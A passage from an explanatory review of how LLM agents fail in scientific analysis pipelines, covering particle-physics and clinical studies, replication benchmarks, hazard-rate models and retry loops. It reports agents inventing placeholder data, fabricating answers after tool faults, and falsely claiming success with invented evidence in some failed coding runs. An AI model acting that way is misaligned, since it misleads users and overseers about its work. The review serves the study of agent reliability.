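Σᵢ wᵢ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qᵢ).

Reach depends heavily on the weights. With six equal weights, a run that fails only the last stage would get 0.83 instead of 0.50. Reach also excludes anything the agent does correctly after its first failure. Recording only the first failure, as the evaluators of an agent called DrSai did, has the same limitation.

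The stage where a run first fails may not be the stage where the agent made its mistake. Menzo and colleagues check the first five stages for the right kind and quantity of output, and only the last for correct physics. An agent that simulated 100 collisions of the wrong process could pass the second stage and fail at the sixth. To locate such a mistake, an evaluator can replace the output of one stage at a time with the reference version and rerun the later stages. If replacing the collisions corrects the result but replacing only the jets does not, the mistake is in the collisions.

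### What went wrong in the Higgs runs

Gendreau-Distler and colleagues examined the logs of all 175 failed runs from their largest test and sorted the failures into seven types.

| Type of error | Data preparation | Separation | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All event weights are zero | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing intermediate file | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| Wrong use of a supplied function | 1 | 3 | 26 |
| Semantic error | 6 | 5 | 17 |
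| Invented placeholder data | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong column name | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 93 | 25 | 57 |

A semantic error is code that runs but doesn't do what the prompt specified. Semantic errors, zero weights and placeholder data account for 92 of the 175 failures. All three can occur without an error message, so a retry rule triggered by error messages may never catch them.

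The causes of failure differ by stage. Zero weights account for 44 percent of failures in data preparation, where the agent has to find the right columns in unfamiliar files. Wrong function calls account for 46 percent of failures in setting category boundaries, where the agent has to call the researchers' functions repeatedly and keep track of the results. Missing files occur at every stage, even though correct inputs were always available. The researchers attribute the missing files to agents losing track of file paths. For their later comparison of models, they wrote the input locations into the prompt and divided data preparation into three parts.

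That comparison produced too many logs to sort by hand, so they used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to classify them. The prompt described the workflow, listed the seven types, and instructed the model to choose the single most fitting one, preferring root causes over superficial error messages. The model received the full log of each run and a second log that compared the output with the reference. It had to answer with only the name of the type.

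### Checking the labels

Such a label can be misleading, as in the run with one boundary too many. The classifier labeled the failure a semantic error and attributed it to a supervisor misunderstanding the user. The researchers attribute it to a starting value missing from the agent's script, but the numbers in their logs suggest another cause.

| Boundaries placed | Significance in the reference | Significance in the agent's script |
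|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.686 | Not recorded |
| 1 | 0.860 | 0.686 |
| 2 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 3 | Already stopped | 0.936 |

The agent's script and the reference agree to 15 digits on the total after two boundaries. After one boundary, the reference total is 0.860, but the script has 0.686, which is the value for zero boundaries. The script got this value from a function that the researchers supplied, which the prompt described as returning the new boundary and the "resulting significance". With 0.860, the second boundary would have improved the total by only 4.5 percent, and the script would have stopped there, as the reference did. With 0.686, the improvement appeared to be 31 percent, so the script continued.

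The supplied function therefore seems to have returned a wrong value on its first call. The agent could have noticed the error by checking the significance with another supplied function, but it hardly misunderstood its instructions. None of the seven types covers a fault in the task itself, so "other" was the only correct answer the classifier could have chosen.

Gendreau-Distler and colleagues don't report how often the classifier's labels agree with an expert's. A first test would be for two experts to label the same sample of failures without seeing the model's labels or each other's. Their raw agreement is misleading if some types are common. In data preparation, two people who assigned labels at random in the proportions of the table would agree 27 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

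κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on 70 percent of the failures would give (0.70 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or about 0.59. The model can't be expected to agree with the experts much better than they agree with each other.

Two experts may agree on a label and still be wrong about the cause, because the same error message may mislead both. A stronger test is to repair the supposed cause and run the analysis again. If a run fails because of a wrong column name, correcting the name should make it succeed, or at least get further. In the boundary example, replacing 0.686 with 0.860 would have shown within a minute whether that value was the cause. The classifier should also be able to choose several causes, since a missing file may lead an agent to invent data that then have no weights.

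gpt-oss-120b was also among the models whose failures it sorted, so its error rate, like that of Collider-Bench's judge, should be measured separately for each model.

### A clinical analysis in five stages

Failures in medicine follow a similar pattern. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a study from University College London, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on records of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital for a disease that destroys central vision. The researchers looked at five stages: asking a research question, writing a statistical plan, selecting the patients, running the statistics, and describing the results. They used published results and code from an earlier analysis for comparison.

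The agent worked in three modes (an ordinary chat, a coding tool and a more autonomous assistant) and with three levels of instruction (the data alone, the data and an aim, or the data and a complete plan). Each combination was run three times, for a total of 27 runs, and 18 of them included an analysis.

All nine plans that the agent wrote named the right statistical methods, and the simplest estimates, the median times until vision improved or declined, hardly varied between the 17 completed analyses. Most of the problems came from a few lines of code. For the first outcome, the time until an eye could read 70 letters on a chart, the reference analysis included 5,978 eyes. When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of nine runs included only 5,794, because the code excluded eyes with values exactly on a boundary. All six runs in the chat and coding modes made this mistake. Repeating the analysis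 and comparing the counts would therefore have seemed to confirm the wrong number.

A complete plan mostly fixed the patient selection but not the next stage. The main result is a hazard ratio of 1.434, meaning that eyes that could read five more letters at the start reached the target at a 43 percent higher rate. The run-by-run results for the nine analyses with a complete plan allow a calculation of conditional rates:

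| Check | Runs that pass | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis finishes | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| It includes the right number of eyes | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| The hazard ratio is close to the reference | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| All three | 4 of 9 | 44% |

The other hazard ratios were between 1.22 and 1.26. The plan included an explicit instruction to leave the number of injections out of the model, with an explanation, but according to the study the code included it anyway, even in runs whose hazard ratio was correct. None of the nine would pass if success also required following the plan.

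Good plans did not lead to good code. The most precise plan came from a run whose script crashed, and the most detailed came from a run that included the injections, contrary to its own plan. The run with the vaguest plan selected the right patients. Nine plans are too few to establish that planning and coding skills are unrelated, but they give no evidence that a run that starts well will continue well.

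Some early errors also have little effect on the final result. One run that left out the 184 eyes still produced a hazard ratio of 1.427. A strict end-to-end rate counts that run as a failure, which is appropriate if someone will reuse the patient list but too strict if they need only the ratio. Other early errors lead to wrong conclusions. In one run, the code split the patients' histories into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, and the hazard ratio for another outcome came out in the wrong direction. The agent then reported that patients with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time, and gave a plausible explanation for it.

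Later checks found faults in the reference too. Several variables violated an assumption of the statistical model, and the original code ignored that some patients contributed two eyes. The agent did not test the assumption in any of its original analyses, though it ran diagnostic checks in 17 of 18 cases when the researchers asked. An agent that corrected these faults without being asked might have lost marks because its results differed from the reference values.

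The study covers one dataset and one model, and its three modes also differ in the tools they offer. The errors it reports are more useful as a list of places to check than as a basis for estimating failure rates in clinical research.

### Replication in the social sciences

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) covers far more studies, with less detail about each. A replication tests a published claim on new data. The benchmark contains 39 claims from fields such as economics and psychology, all of which human researchers had already tried to replicate. Those attempts met their criteria for success in 20 cases and failed to in 19, so an agent can't do well by always confirming the original paper.

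The agent extracts information from the paper and searches the web for new data. It then designs and runs the analysis, interprets the output, and decides whether the claim holds. The benchmark divides this work into 3,128 checkpoints. A language model grades most of them against the human team's documents. The table gives average marks out of 100, except in two columns, which give counts.

| Model | Extracting information | Found all the data | Design | Execution | Interpretation | Correct conclusion |
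|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64 | 3 of 19 | 79 | 95 | 91 | 30 of 39 |
| o3 | 61 | 3 of 19 | 84 | 95 | 95 | 26 of 39 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 2 of 19 | 77 | 80 | 82 | 24 of 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 3 of 19 | 69 | 69 | 87 | 19 of 39 |

Finding data was by far the weakest part. Only 19 studies could use data from the web, and no model found all of the human team's sources for more than three of those studies. This result overstates the agents' precision, because the scoring accepts the home page of the US Census Bureau in place of the folder with the right files. However, an agent might find a different dataset that works just as well.

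The benchmark supplies the correct data for the later stages regardless of what the agent finds, so a failed search can't affect them. The high execution marks therefore show only how well agents carry out that stage when given correct inputs. Multiplying the columns would be meaningless, because the marks aren't success rates. A mark of 95 can come from many runs that each miss a little.

A high execution score did not guarantee a correct conclusion. o3 scored 95 for both execution and interpretation but reached the wrong conclusion, or none, on a third of the claims. In one run, an agent translated the original code from R into Python, and the script crashed because it never loaded the data. The agent then added a line to load "data_clean" instead of "data_clean_5pct", the file used in the original analysis. Both files existed, so the script ran but produced the wrong result.

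Stage marks also depend on when an agent does its work. GPT-5 often waited until the execution stage to inspect the data, whereas o3 did more of this during design. Nguyen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's lower design mark to this habit rather than to a real weakness.

The marks also depend on the judge. Three people graded 128 checkpoints from the later stages and agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The correlation with the human grades was 0.66 for GPT-4o, the main judge, and 0.53 for GPT-5. The two models agreed even less with each other, at 0.40. With GPT-5 as the judge, o3's mark for interpretation fell from 95 to 72 and GPT-4o's from 82 to 53, and GPT-5 replaced o3 in first place. Only the large differences between stages are safe to interpret.

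Nguyen and colleagues sorted runtime errors with a script that searched the logs for keywords. On the studies with web data, it found 193 errors for GPT-4o, mostly in loading data, compared with 38 for GPT-5 and 35 for o3. The script counted error messages rather than failed runs, and an agent that repairs its errors may still succeed. It also can't find failures that produce no error message. In the run with the wrong file, the log contained an error message before the agent's faulty repair but none after it.

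All four models are now old. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) reports that the benchmark is now part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a standardized testing system at Princeton, which should make it easier to repeat the tests on newer models.

### The constant-hazard model

If failures came at a steady rate, one number would be enough to predict how an agent does on an analysis of any length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed such a model. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, where the minutes are those that a person would need for the task. An agent with a half-life of *h* then completes a task of length *t* with probability

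S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Ord attributes this to long tasks consisting of many small steps, all of which have to succeed. This amounts to multiplying the success rates of independent stages, with each rate determined by the stage's length.

The data came from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Ord's model assumes a constant failure rate, and it predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time is log(0.8)/log(0.5), or 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that, across the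 models METR tested, the lengths were four to six times shorter at 80 percent than at 50 percent, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. The agents thus failed more often on short tasks, relative to long ones, than a constant rate would predict.

Ord has since changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he concludes that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate, and that the rate falls during a task. But curves like METR's can't establish that the rate falls within a task, because each point on them comes from different tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of 10 minutes on half of its tasks and 100 minutes on the rest. It would complete 72 percent of 10-minute tasks. From that figure, a single constant rate would predict 26 percent for 40-minute tasks, but the agent would complete 41 percent. The failure rate would seem to fall even though it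 is constant within every task. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to his first paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when a curve of the type METR fits seems to show a falling failure rate, the rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Repeated runs help distinguish these possibilities because they show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. When Zhao reanalyzed METR's repeated runs, none of the main tests gave clear evidence of a falling rate, and for some leading models they pointed to a rising one. Both results assume that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length.

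To test that assumption, Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple calculations in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version, and the short version was identical to the first half of the long one. Over eight runs of each of 100 chains, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a repeat with different sampling settings, the difference arose near the end of the short version. Among runs that were correct through step 18, 1.8 percent failed in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4 percent when it continued to step 48.

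In a further experiment, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger drop when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps. These were single answers by small models without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents that write code. But the experiments show that a step can become harder simply because it is part of a longer task.

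The stage data from scientific pipelines can't test Ord's model directly, because nobody has published how long a person would need for each stage. For the Higgs pipeline to have a constant failure rate, data preparation would have to take a person about 4.6 times as long as separating signal from background, and 1.8 times as long as setting the boundaries. Those ratios are plausible, since data preparation combines three stages, while the separation stage mostly calls a ready-made function.

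The causes of failure fit the model less well. Zero weights caused 41 of the 93 failures in data preparation, and a single inequality removed the same 184 eyes from seven clinical analyses. Failures in these pipelines cluster at a few difficult decisions, and a long stretch of routine work may add almost no risk. If such decisions are scattered through many tasks, the average across those tasks could still look like a constant rate, which is all Ord claimed in the first paper. The number of difficult decisions in a particular pipeline probably predicts its risk of failure better than its length does.

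Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24. Its failure rate fell to between 1.4 and 4.6 percent for each block of six steps, about the same as in the short version. Tests of single stages with correct inputs may therefore overestimate how well an agent will do in the middle of a pipeline. Dividing a long analysis into separate tasks might reduce failures somewhat in real work, but only if someone can verify each intermediate result before the agent continues.

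## What retries and self-correction repair

A scaffold that checks each intermediate result can also repeat the stage that failed, instead of giving up on the run. An agent can get another attempt in three ways:

- In a fresh run, it starts the whole analysis again, with nothing left over from the previous attempt.
- In a repeated step, the scaffold discards the failed output and sends the model the same request again.
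- In a guided repair, the model receives its own faulty code and the error message, and writes a new version.

Researchers often use "retries" for both rerunning a whole pipeline and repeating a failed step, but the effects can differ greatly. Suppose a pipeline has 12 steps, each of which succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. A complete run succeeds 0.8¹², or about 7 percent, of the time, and six fresh runs have a 35 percent chance of producing at least one success. If the scaffold can instead repeat each failed step up to five times, the pipeline succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. But this works only if a check detects the failed step and the model's output varies between attempts.

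Evaluators sometimes allow extra attempts too. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, reruns a task if the answer is empty or unreadable, a tool fails or the time runs out, but never because the answer is wrong. This keeps technical faults out of the score, but it also removes the penalty for unreadable answers. An agent that gives a readable answer in 80 percent of runs, and is right in 75 percent of those, succeeds in 60 percent of single runs. It would score 75 percent if the evaluators reran it until every answer was readable.

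### The correction loop

Guided repair usually works much like the supervisor and coder in the Higgs pipeline. The model writes code, the scaffold runs it, and a check determines whether the attempt failed. If it did, the model receives the code and the error message and writes a new version. The loop ends when an attempt passes the check or no retries remain.

A retry loop can repair only the faults that its check detects, because a missed fault doesn't trigger another attempt. The check may detect only crashes, or it may also test file formats, run prepared tests, or have a language model review the output.

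### What the retry curve reveals

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before. The success rate with *r* retries is then simply pass@k for *r* + 1 attempts:

S(r) = 1 − (1 − p)ʳ⁺¹.

With *p* = 0.5 and three retries, this gives 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 percent.

Now suppose that the agent can never repair a share *u* of cases, perhaps because it misunderstands the file format every time. The success rate becomes

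S(r) = (1 − u) [1 − (1 − p)ʳ⁺¹].

If *u* is 40 percent and *p* is still 0.5 in the other cases, three retries give a success rate of 0.6 × 0.94, or 56 percent. More retries cannot raise it above 60 percent.

| Retries | p = 0.5 in every case | p = 0.5, but 40% of cases unrepairable | p = 0.3 in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 45% | 51% |
| 3 | 94% | 56% | 76% |
| 5 | 98% | 59% | 88% |
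| 9 | 99.9% | 59.9% | 97% |

The agents in the last two columns have the same success rate without retries, but their rates differ by 20 points after three retries. A test without retries would not show this difference. A curve that keeps rising toward 100 percent indicates chance failures, while one that flattens early indicates systematic ones.

A plateau doesn't show whether the systematic fault lies in the model or in the task. In the Higgs pipeline, for example, a supplied function seems to have returned a wrong value. Real attempts also aren't fully independent, because in a guided repair the model sees its failed code and may keep returning to the same idea.

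### Twelve sub-tasks at BESIII

*DrSai* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of retry limits in a physics pipeline. DrSai is an agent system for BESIII, a detector at Beijing's electron-positron collider. The system measures branching fractions, the shares of a particle's decays that produce particular sets of other particles.

After a planning step, DrSai divides a measurement into 12 sub-tasks, and a host agent assigns each one to a specialist agent. The agents write the settings for an analysis program and generate the program, then do the same for the simulation jobs and submit them. Next, they list the variables in the resulting file, write the settings for a plot and draw it, and write the settings for a fit and run it. Finally, they write a script that calculates the branching fraction, run it and summarize the work. Most of the "code" the models write is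 structured settings, which templates written by the BESIII physicists turn into programs.

He and colleagues ran ten measurement requests ten times each, for a total of 100 runs per model. They calculated the success rate for every sub-task with retry limits of one, five and nine. When a sub-task failed repeatedly, they recorded only the first failure, so that later mistakes would not hide the original cause. They distinguished eight failure modes.

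| Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Speaker mismatch | The wrong agent responds |
| Tool call missing | The agent writes text, or stops, when it should call a tool |
| Tool call mismatch | The agent calls the wrong tool, or one that doesn't exist |
| Spurious tool call | The agent calls a tool when the sub-task needs only text |
| Structural inconsistency | The arguments or the output don't have the required format |
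| Invalid variables | The settings name a variable that isn't in the data file |
| Planning formalization failure | The plan isn't a table that the software can read |
| Refinement exhaustion | Nine retries pass without a success |

None of these covers a result that is well-formed but wrong. Refinement exhaustion differs from the rest because it describes how a sub-task ended, not what caused the failure.

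At a limit of one, the models had the most trouble with four sub-tasks: the simulation job settings, the plot, the fit, and the script for the final calculation. They often chose the wrong agent for the simulation settings, and they used nonexistent variable names for the plot and the fit. Higher limits helped most models a lot. Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-5.2 succeeded almost every time on most sub-tasks, so most of their failures must have been due to chance.

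Retries hardly helped two older models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 often failed to start a tool call, and additional attempts rarely changed that. GPT-4o usually chose the right tool but gave it invalid arguments, and it still failed some sub-tasks after nine retries. DeepSeek-R1 also used up to about 100,000 characters per sub-task, while the successful models typically needed about 10,000.

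He and colleagues first compared five models, then added three newer ones during the journal's review. One of these, GLM-5.2, had the highest overall success rate of all eight but also cost the most. Another, DeepSeek-v4-flash, often failed to produce the required structured output and had a lower success rate than some older models. He and colleagues suspect that it reasons too much about simple requests. Running the same model with less reasoning would test this.

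The overall success rate uses a lenient criterion that counts a run as a success if it produces two plots, one of the chosen variable and one of the fit. The branching fraction comes later in the pipeline, so a run can succeed without calculating it correctly, or at all. In a separate test on simulated data with known branching fractions, DrSai measured a branching fraction of 0.99 in a thousand for one decay, when the true value was 0.64 in a thousand. The decay produces two pions that are easily confused with two others in the same event. He et al. explain this bias and leave such decays out of their main validation, but a run with the same error would still count as a success.

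### Calls and tokens in the Higgs pipeline

Gendreau-Distler and colleagues allowed up to five corrections in their large test of Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to three in their comparison of 20 models. They chose five because further attempts had rarely helped in preliminary experiments and cost much more. More than half of the remaining failures were of types that can occur without an error message, which may explain why further attempts rarely helped. The success rates from the large test include the corrections, so they don't show how often the first script was right.

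With three corrections, the maximum is seven model calls per step. The supervisor makes one call to write the first instructions, and each of up to three rounds adds one call to the coder and one to the supervisor (1 + 3 × 2 = 7). But three rounds produce only three scripts, so the limit seems to allow a first attempt and two corrections, not three. This fits the published log, which labels its first script "attempt 1/3". A fourth attempt would raise the success rate from 88 to 94 percent at *p* = 0.5.

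The group also measures effort with a quantity it calls agent work:

agent work = (total tokens − user tokens) / user tokens.

The run that placed one boundary too many used 6,980 tokens, of which 1,418 were the user's prompt. Its agent work was therefore (6,980 − 1,418)/1,418, or 3.9. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the published token shares correspond to an agent work of roughly 600 to 1,100. A few more corrections can't explain such a large gap. Perhaps the models differ in how much hidden reasoning they do, or the group counted the tokens differently. Agent work is hard to compare between studies unless they state which tokens they include. A longer prompt also tends to lower the ratio, even if the agent does the same work.

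Low agent work doesn't mean that an agent is robust. The run with the extra boundary needed no corrections, yet it failed. Another agent might make all seven calls and repair every error. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues found that some successful models got the script right immediately, while others needed many repairs. A model that makes nearly the same number of calls in every run may repeat its mistakes just as consistently.

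### Whether the error message helps

A guided repair gives the model both another attempt and information about what went wrong. Necula (2026) separated the two in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions, such as the gap between female and male unemployment, from the databases of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. It answered each question three times under several conditions.

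Three conditions used the same initial prompt, which included a description of the dataset. In the first, the model had a single attempt. In the second, it had up to three attempts and received an error message after a crash or badly formatted output. In the third, it also had up to three attempts, but the scaffold sent the original request again, without the failed program or any sign that it had failed. The table breaks down the 90 runs in each condition, using Necula's published counts.

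| | One attempt | Retries with error messages | Retries without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt correct | 46 | 55 | 59 |
| First attempt ran but gave a wrong answer | 23 | 15 | 15 |
| First attempt visibly failed | 21 | 20 | 16 |
| Corrected by a retry | – | 14 | 10 |
| Ran after a retry but gave a wrong answer | – | 6 | 3 |
| Correct in the end | 46 (51%) | 69 (77%) | 69 (77%) |
| Average attempts | 1 | 1.23 | 1.19 |

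Both kinds of retry ended with 69 correct answers. Retries with messages corrected 70 percent of the runs in which the scaffold used them, compared with 67 percent for retries without messages. The 95 percent interval for the difference in final accuracy runs from −12 to +13 points, so messages could still provide a modest benefit. The messages also contained little information and did not indicate whether the program had selected the right data.

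Retries corrected 14 and 10 runs, or 16 and 11 percent of the total, so they explain only part of the 26-point improvement over a single attempt that Necula attributes to the retry budget. The rest came from better first attempts, which can only be chance, because the prompts were identical at that point.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared repair guided by feedback messages with independent new samples on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. With up to five attempts, repair scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher than new samples for two models, 3 points lower for the smallest model, and the same for the fourth. The repairs ran at temperature zero and the new samples at 0.8, so the feedback messages may not explain the differences.

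Repair also used fewer tokens, for example 112,000 instead of 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B. But the repair loop stopped at the first success, while the other method drew all five samples for every problem. At about 280 tokens per sample, stopping once a sample passed would probably have used fewer than 100,000 tokens. Showing the model an error message is therefore not clearly better than drawing a new sample, at least for short programs.

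### Crashes that become silent failures

In Necula's experiment, every program that received error messages eventually ran, but 21 of the 90 answers were still wrong. Six of those came from the 20 repaired runs. A user could have seen that these six had failed before the repair, but afterward they looked like successes. The loop produced 14 more correct answers but also raised the number of silent failures from 15 to 21.

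This can happen because the model only has to make the error message disappear. If a script crashes because a column is missing, the correct repair is to find the right column, but filling the column with zeros also stops the crash. In the replication study, for example, an agent loaded the wrong data file to fix a crash.

However, retries are not the main source of silent failures. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made tools fail in 2,100 runs by four agents. Some faults blocked access to a file, while others returned only part of the data. The agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17 percent of all runs, and in 38 percent of runs with incomplete data. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had added up only half of the rows. Kaynar and colleagues call all such answers fabrications, although this agent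 correctly added the numbers it had.

Agents that repeated a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated an answer in 7 percent of runs, compared with 21 percent for those that repeated it once or not at all. The type of fault probably explains most of this difference. Incomplete data don't cause a visible failure, so nearly all runs with that fault fall in the second group. When access was denied outright, the fabrication rate stayed between 11 and 15 percent however often the agent retried.

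Trying again doesn't help if the agent doesn't know what to change. In *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of online services that agents use as tools, 94 runs ended with a search that returned no rows. In 11 of them, the agent tried other search terms, such as "security" instead of "information_security", but still found nothing.

Agents can also spend a long time repairing the wrong problem. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 runs by coding agents using 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In 71 percent of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. In 24 percent of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining time on the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39 percent of all the steps that agents took after their runs were beyond recovery.

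In 26 percent of failed runs, the agent claimed success and gave false evidence for it, usually after the point from which no run recovered. Annotators identified that point in hindsight, but the timing suggests that some agents falsely report success when their repairs fail.

Successful recovery attempts took a median of 5 steps, and unsuccessful ones took 12. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend limiting repair effort. The difference is weaker evidence for a limit than it appears, because a successful attempt ends as soon as it works, while an unsuccessful one can continue until the run stops. To choose a limit, an evaluator needs to know how many attempts still succeed after each additional step.

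### Self-correction with and without outside feedback

A model can also review its own answer without running anything. Whether this helps depends on how often it fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Let *a* be the accuracy before the review, *w* the probability that the model corrects a wrong answer, and *b* the probability that it changes a right answer to a wrong one. The new accuracy is

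a(1 − b) + (1 − a)w.

If a model starts with 80 percent of its answers right, then corrects 30 percent of the wrong ones and spoils 10 percent of the right ones, its accuracy falls to 78 percent. The model is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. Reliable tests avoid this problem because the loop stops as soon as an answer passes, so right answers are never revised.

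Early results on self-correction were mixed. In 2023, the methods Self-Refine and Reflexion improved models' results by having them criticize and revise their own work. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that models can't reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Olausson and colleagues found that repair helped GPT-4 substantially but often didn't help GPT-3.5.

Newer models make better use of feedback. Arimbur tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025, with up to four repair rounds after the first attempt. All of them improved, by 5 to 17 points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on MBPP, another set of short problems. These scores can't fall, because a problem counts as solved once any attempt passes. The error messages also came from the same tests that decided the score, and a scientist analyzing a new measurement has no such tests.

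How often the models repaired an error depended heavily on its type. On HumanEval, they repaired about 77 percent of undefined names and 66 percent of syntax errors, but only 45 percent of programs that ran and gave a wrong result. An error message identifies an undefined name, while a failed test shows only that something in the logic is wrong. In a scientific analysis, too, code with an error often runs and gives a wrong result, and there may be no test to detect it.

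Without feedback, stronger models may gain less from self-correction. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarizes a 2026 study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. A strong model makes few easy mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are harder to correct. Arimbur found nearly the opposite when models received test results as feedback. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, repaired 30 percent of its failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 73 percent.

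Feedback from a second model isn't always useful. Kaynar and colleagues first had a stronger model judge whether each answer was fabricated. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 39 were correct and 46 were wrong. They then wrote code that checks whether the numbers in an answer appear in the tools' output and recalculates sums and averages, and kept the model mainly to supervise the steps before the answer. With this system, correct answers rose from 46 to 56 percent and fabrications fell from 17 to 11 percent. In a scientific pipeline, similar code could compare the number of selected events with the number in the input file.

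### Declining returns

Most successful repairs come early. Adding up Arimbur's HumanEval counts for all seven models gives the following picture.

| Repair round | Unsolved before the round | Solved in the round | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

After four rounds, 110 of the 229 initial failures remained. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) allowed up to ten repairs in several programming tools and found that the first three or four produced most of the gains. They ran each configuration only once, but the pattern was similar for all three models.

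Their results also show that a large repair gain can be misleading. One tool solved 4.6 percent more problems after the first repair than before it. When they removed the tests from the initial prompt, the gain was 871 percent. It was larger because the tool started with far fewer correct programs and the first error messages supplied the information missing from the prompt, not because the tool had become better at repair.

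Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe the decline with an exponential curve,

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt),

where *E*₀ is the success rate of the first attempt, *t* the number of repairs and *λ* the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/*λ* attempts, or every 0.9 attempts for Microsoft's Phi-4, whose *λ* is 0.77. Most of the 18 models they tested on HumanEval, many of them small or old, lost 60 to 80 percent of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, which left no decline to measure.

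Adnan and Kuhn interpret the decline as a loss of debugging ability, but it can also arise when ability stays the same, because solving repairable cases leaves a larger share of unrepairable ones. In the earlier example, 40 percent of cases are unrepairable, and the agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each repairable case at every attempt. It solves 30 percent of cases at the first attempt, then 21, 14 and 8 percent of the cases still open on its three retries, a decline of 74 percent from the first attempt to the third retry.

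Restarting the conversation can help show whether later attempts fail because the remaining problems are too hard or because the failed code in the conversation holds the model back. Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation partway through and had the model begin again from the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. They tried two restart points. With the later one, all nine models they list solved more problems, typically about 3 percentage points more. With the earlier one, seven of the nine improved, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 73 to 82 percent. Restarting would have made no difference if the remaining problems had simply been too hard, so the failed code probably does hold models back. However, 3 points is only five problems, and each result seems to come from one pass through the set.

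### How to report retries

A final success rate combines the quality of the first attempt with the effect of retries, so evaluators should report the two separately. The recovery rate is the share of detected failures that end with a correct result, not merely without an error. A complete report on Necula's retries with error messages would show that 61 percent of first attempts were correct and that the loop detected failures in 22 percent of runs and corrected 70 percent of those. It would also show that 77 percent of runs were correct in the end and that the other 23 percent gave a wrong answer without an error.

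The retry limit also needs a precise definition. "Three retries" can mean three attempts or four, and DrSai's limit of one could mean one attempt or two. Giving the total number of attempts avoids the confusion. Readers need to know what triggers a retry, what information the model receives, and whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole run.

The average number of attempts per case should include the cases that fail, because these use every allowed retry. In the example where 40 percent of cases are unrepairable, allowing three retries leads to an average of 2.7 attempts per case, and 59 percent of all attempts go to unrepairable cases. Allowing nine retries raises the average to 5.2 attempts and the unrepairable share to 77 percent, but it raises the success rate by less than 4 percentage points.

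## When completed runs give different scientific results

Two runs can finish without an error, pass every check and still reach different conclusions. Human researchers do the same. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used one dataset to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, which means that estimates for players with darker skin ran from slightly lower odds of a red card to almost three times the odds.

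### Errors, gaps in the instructions and defensible choices

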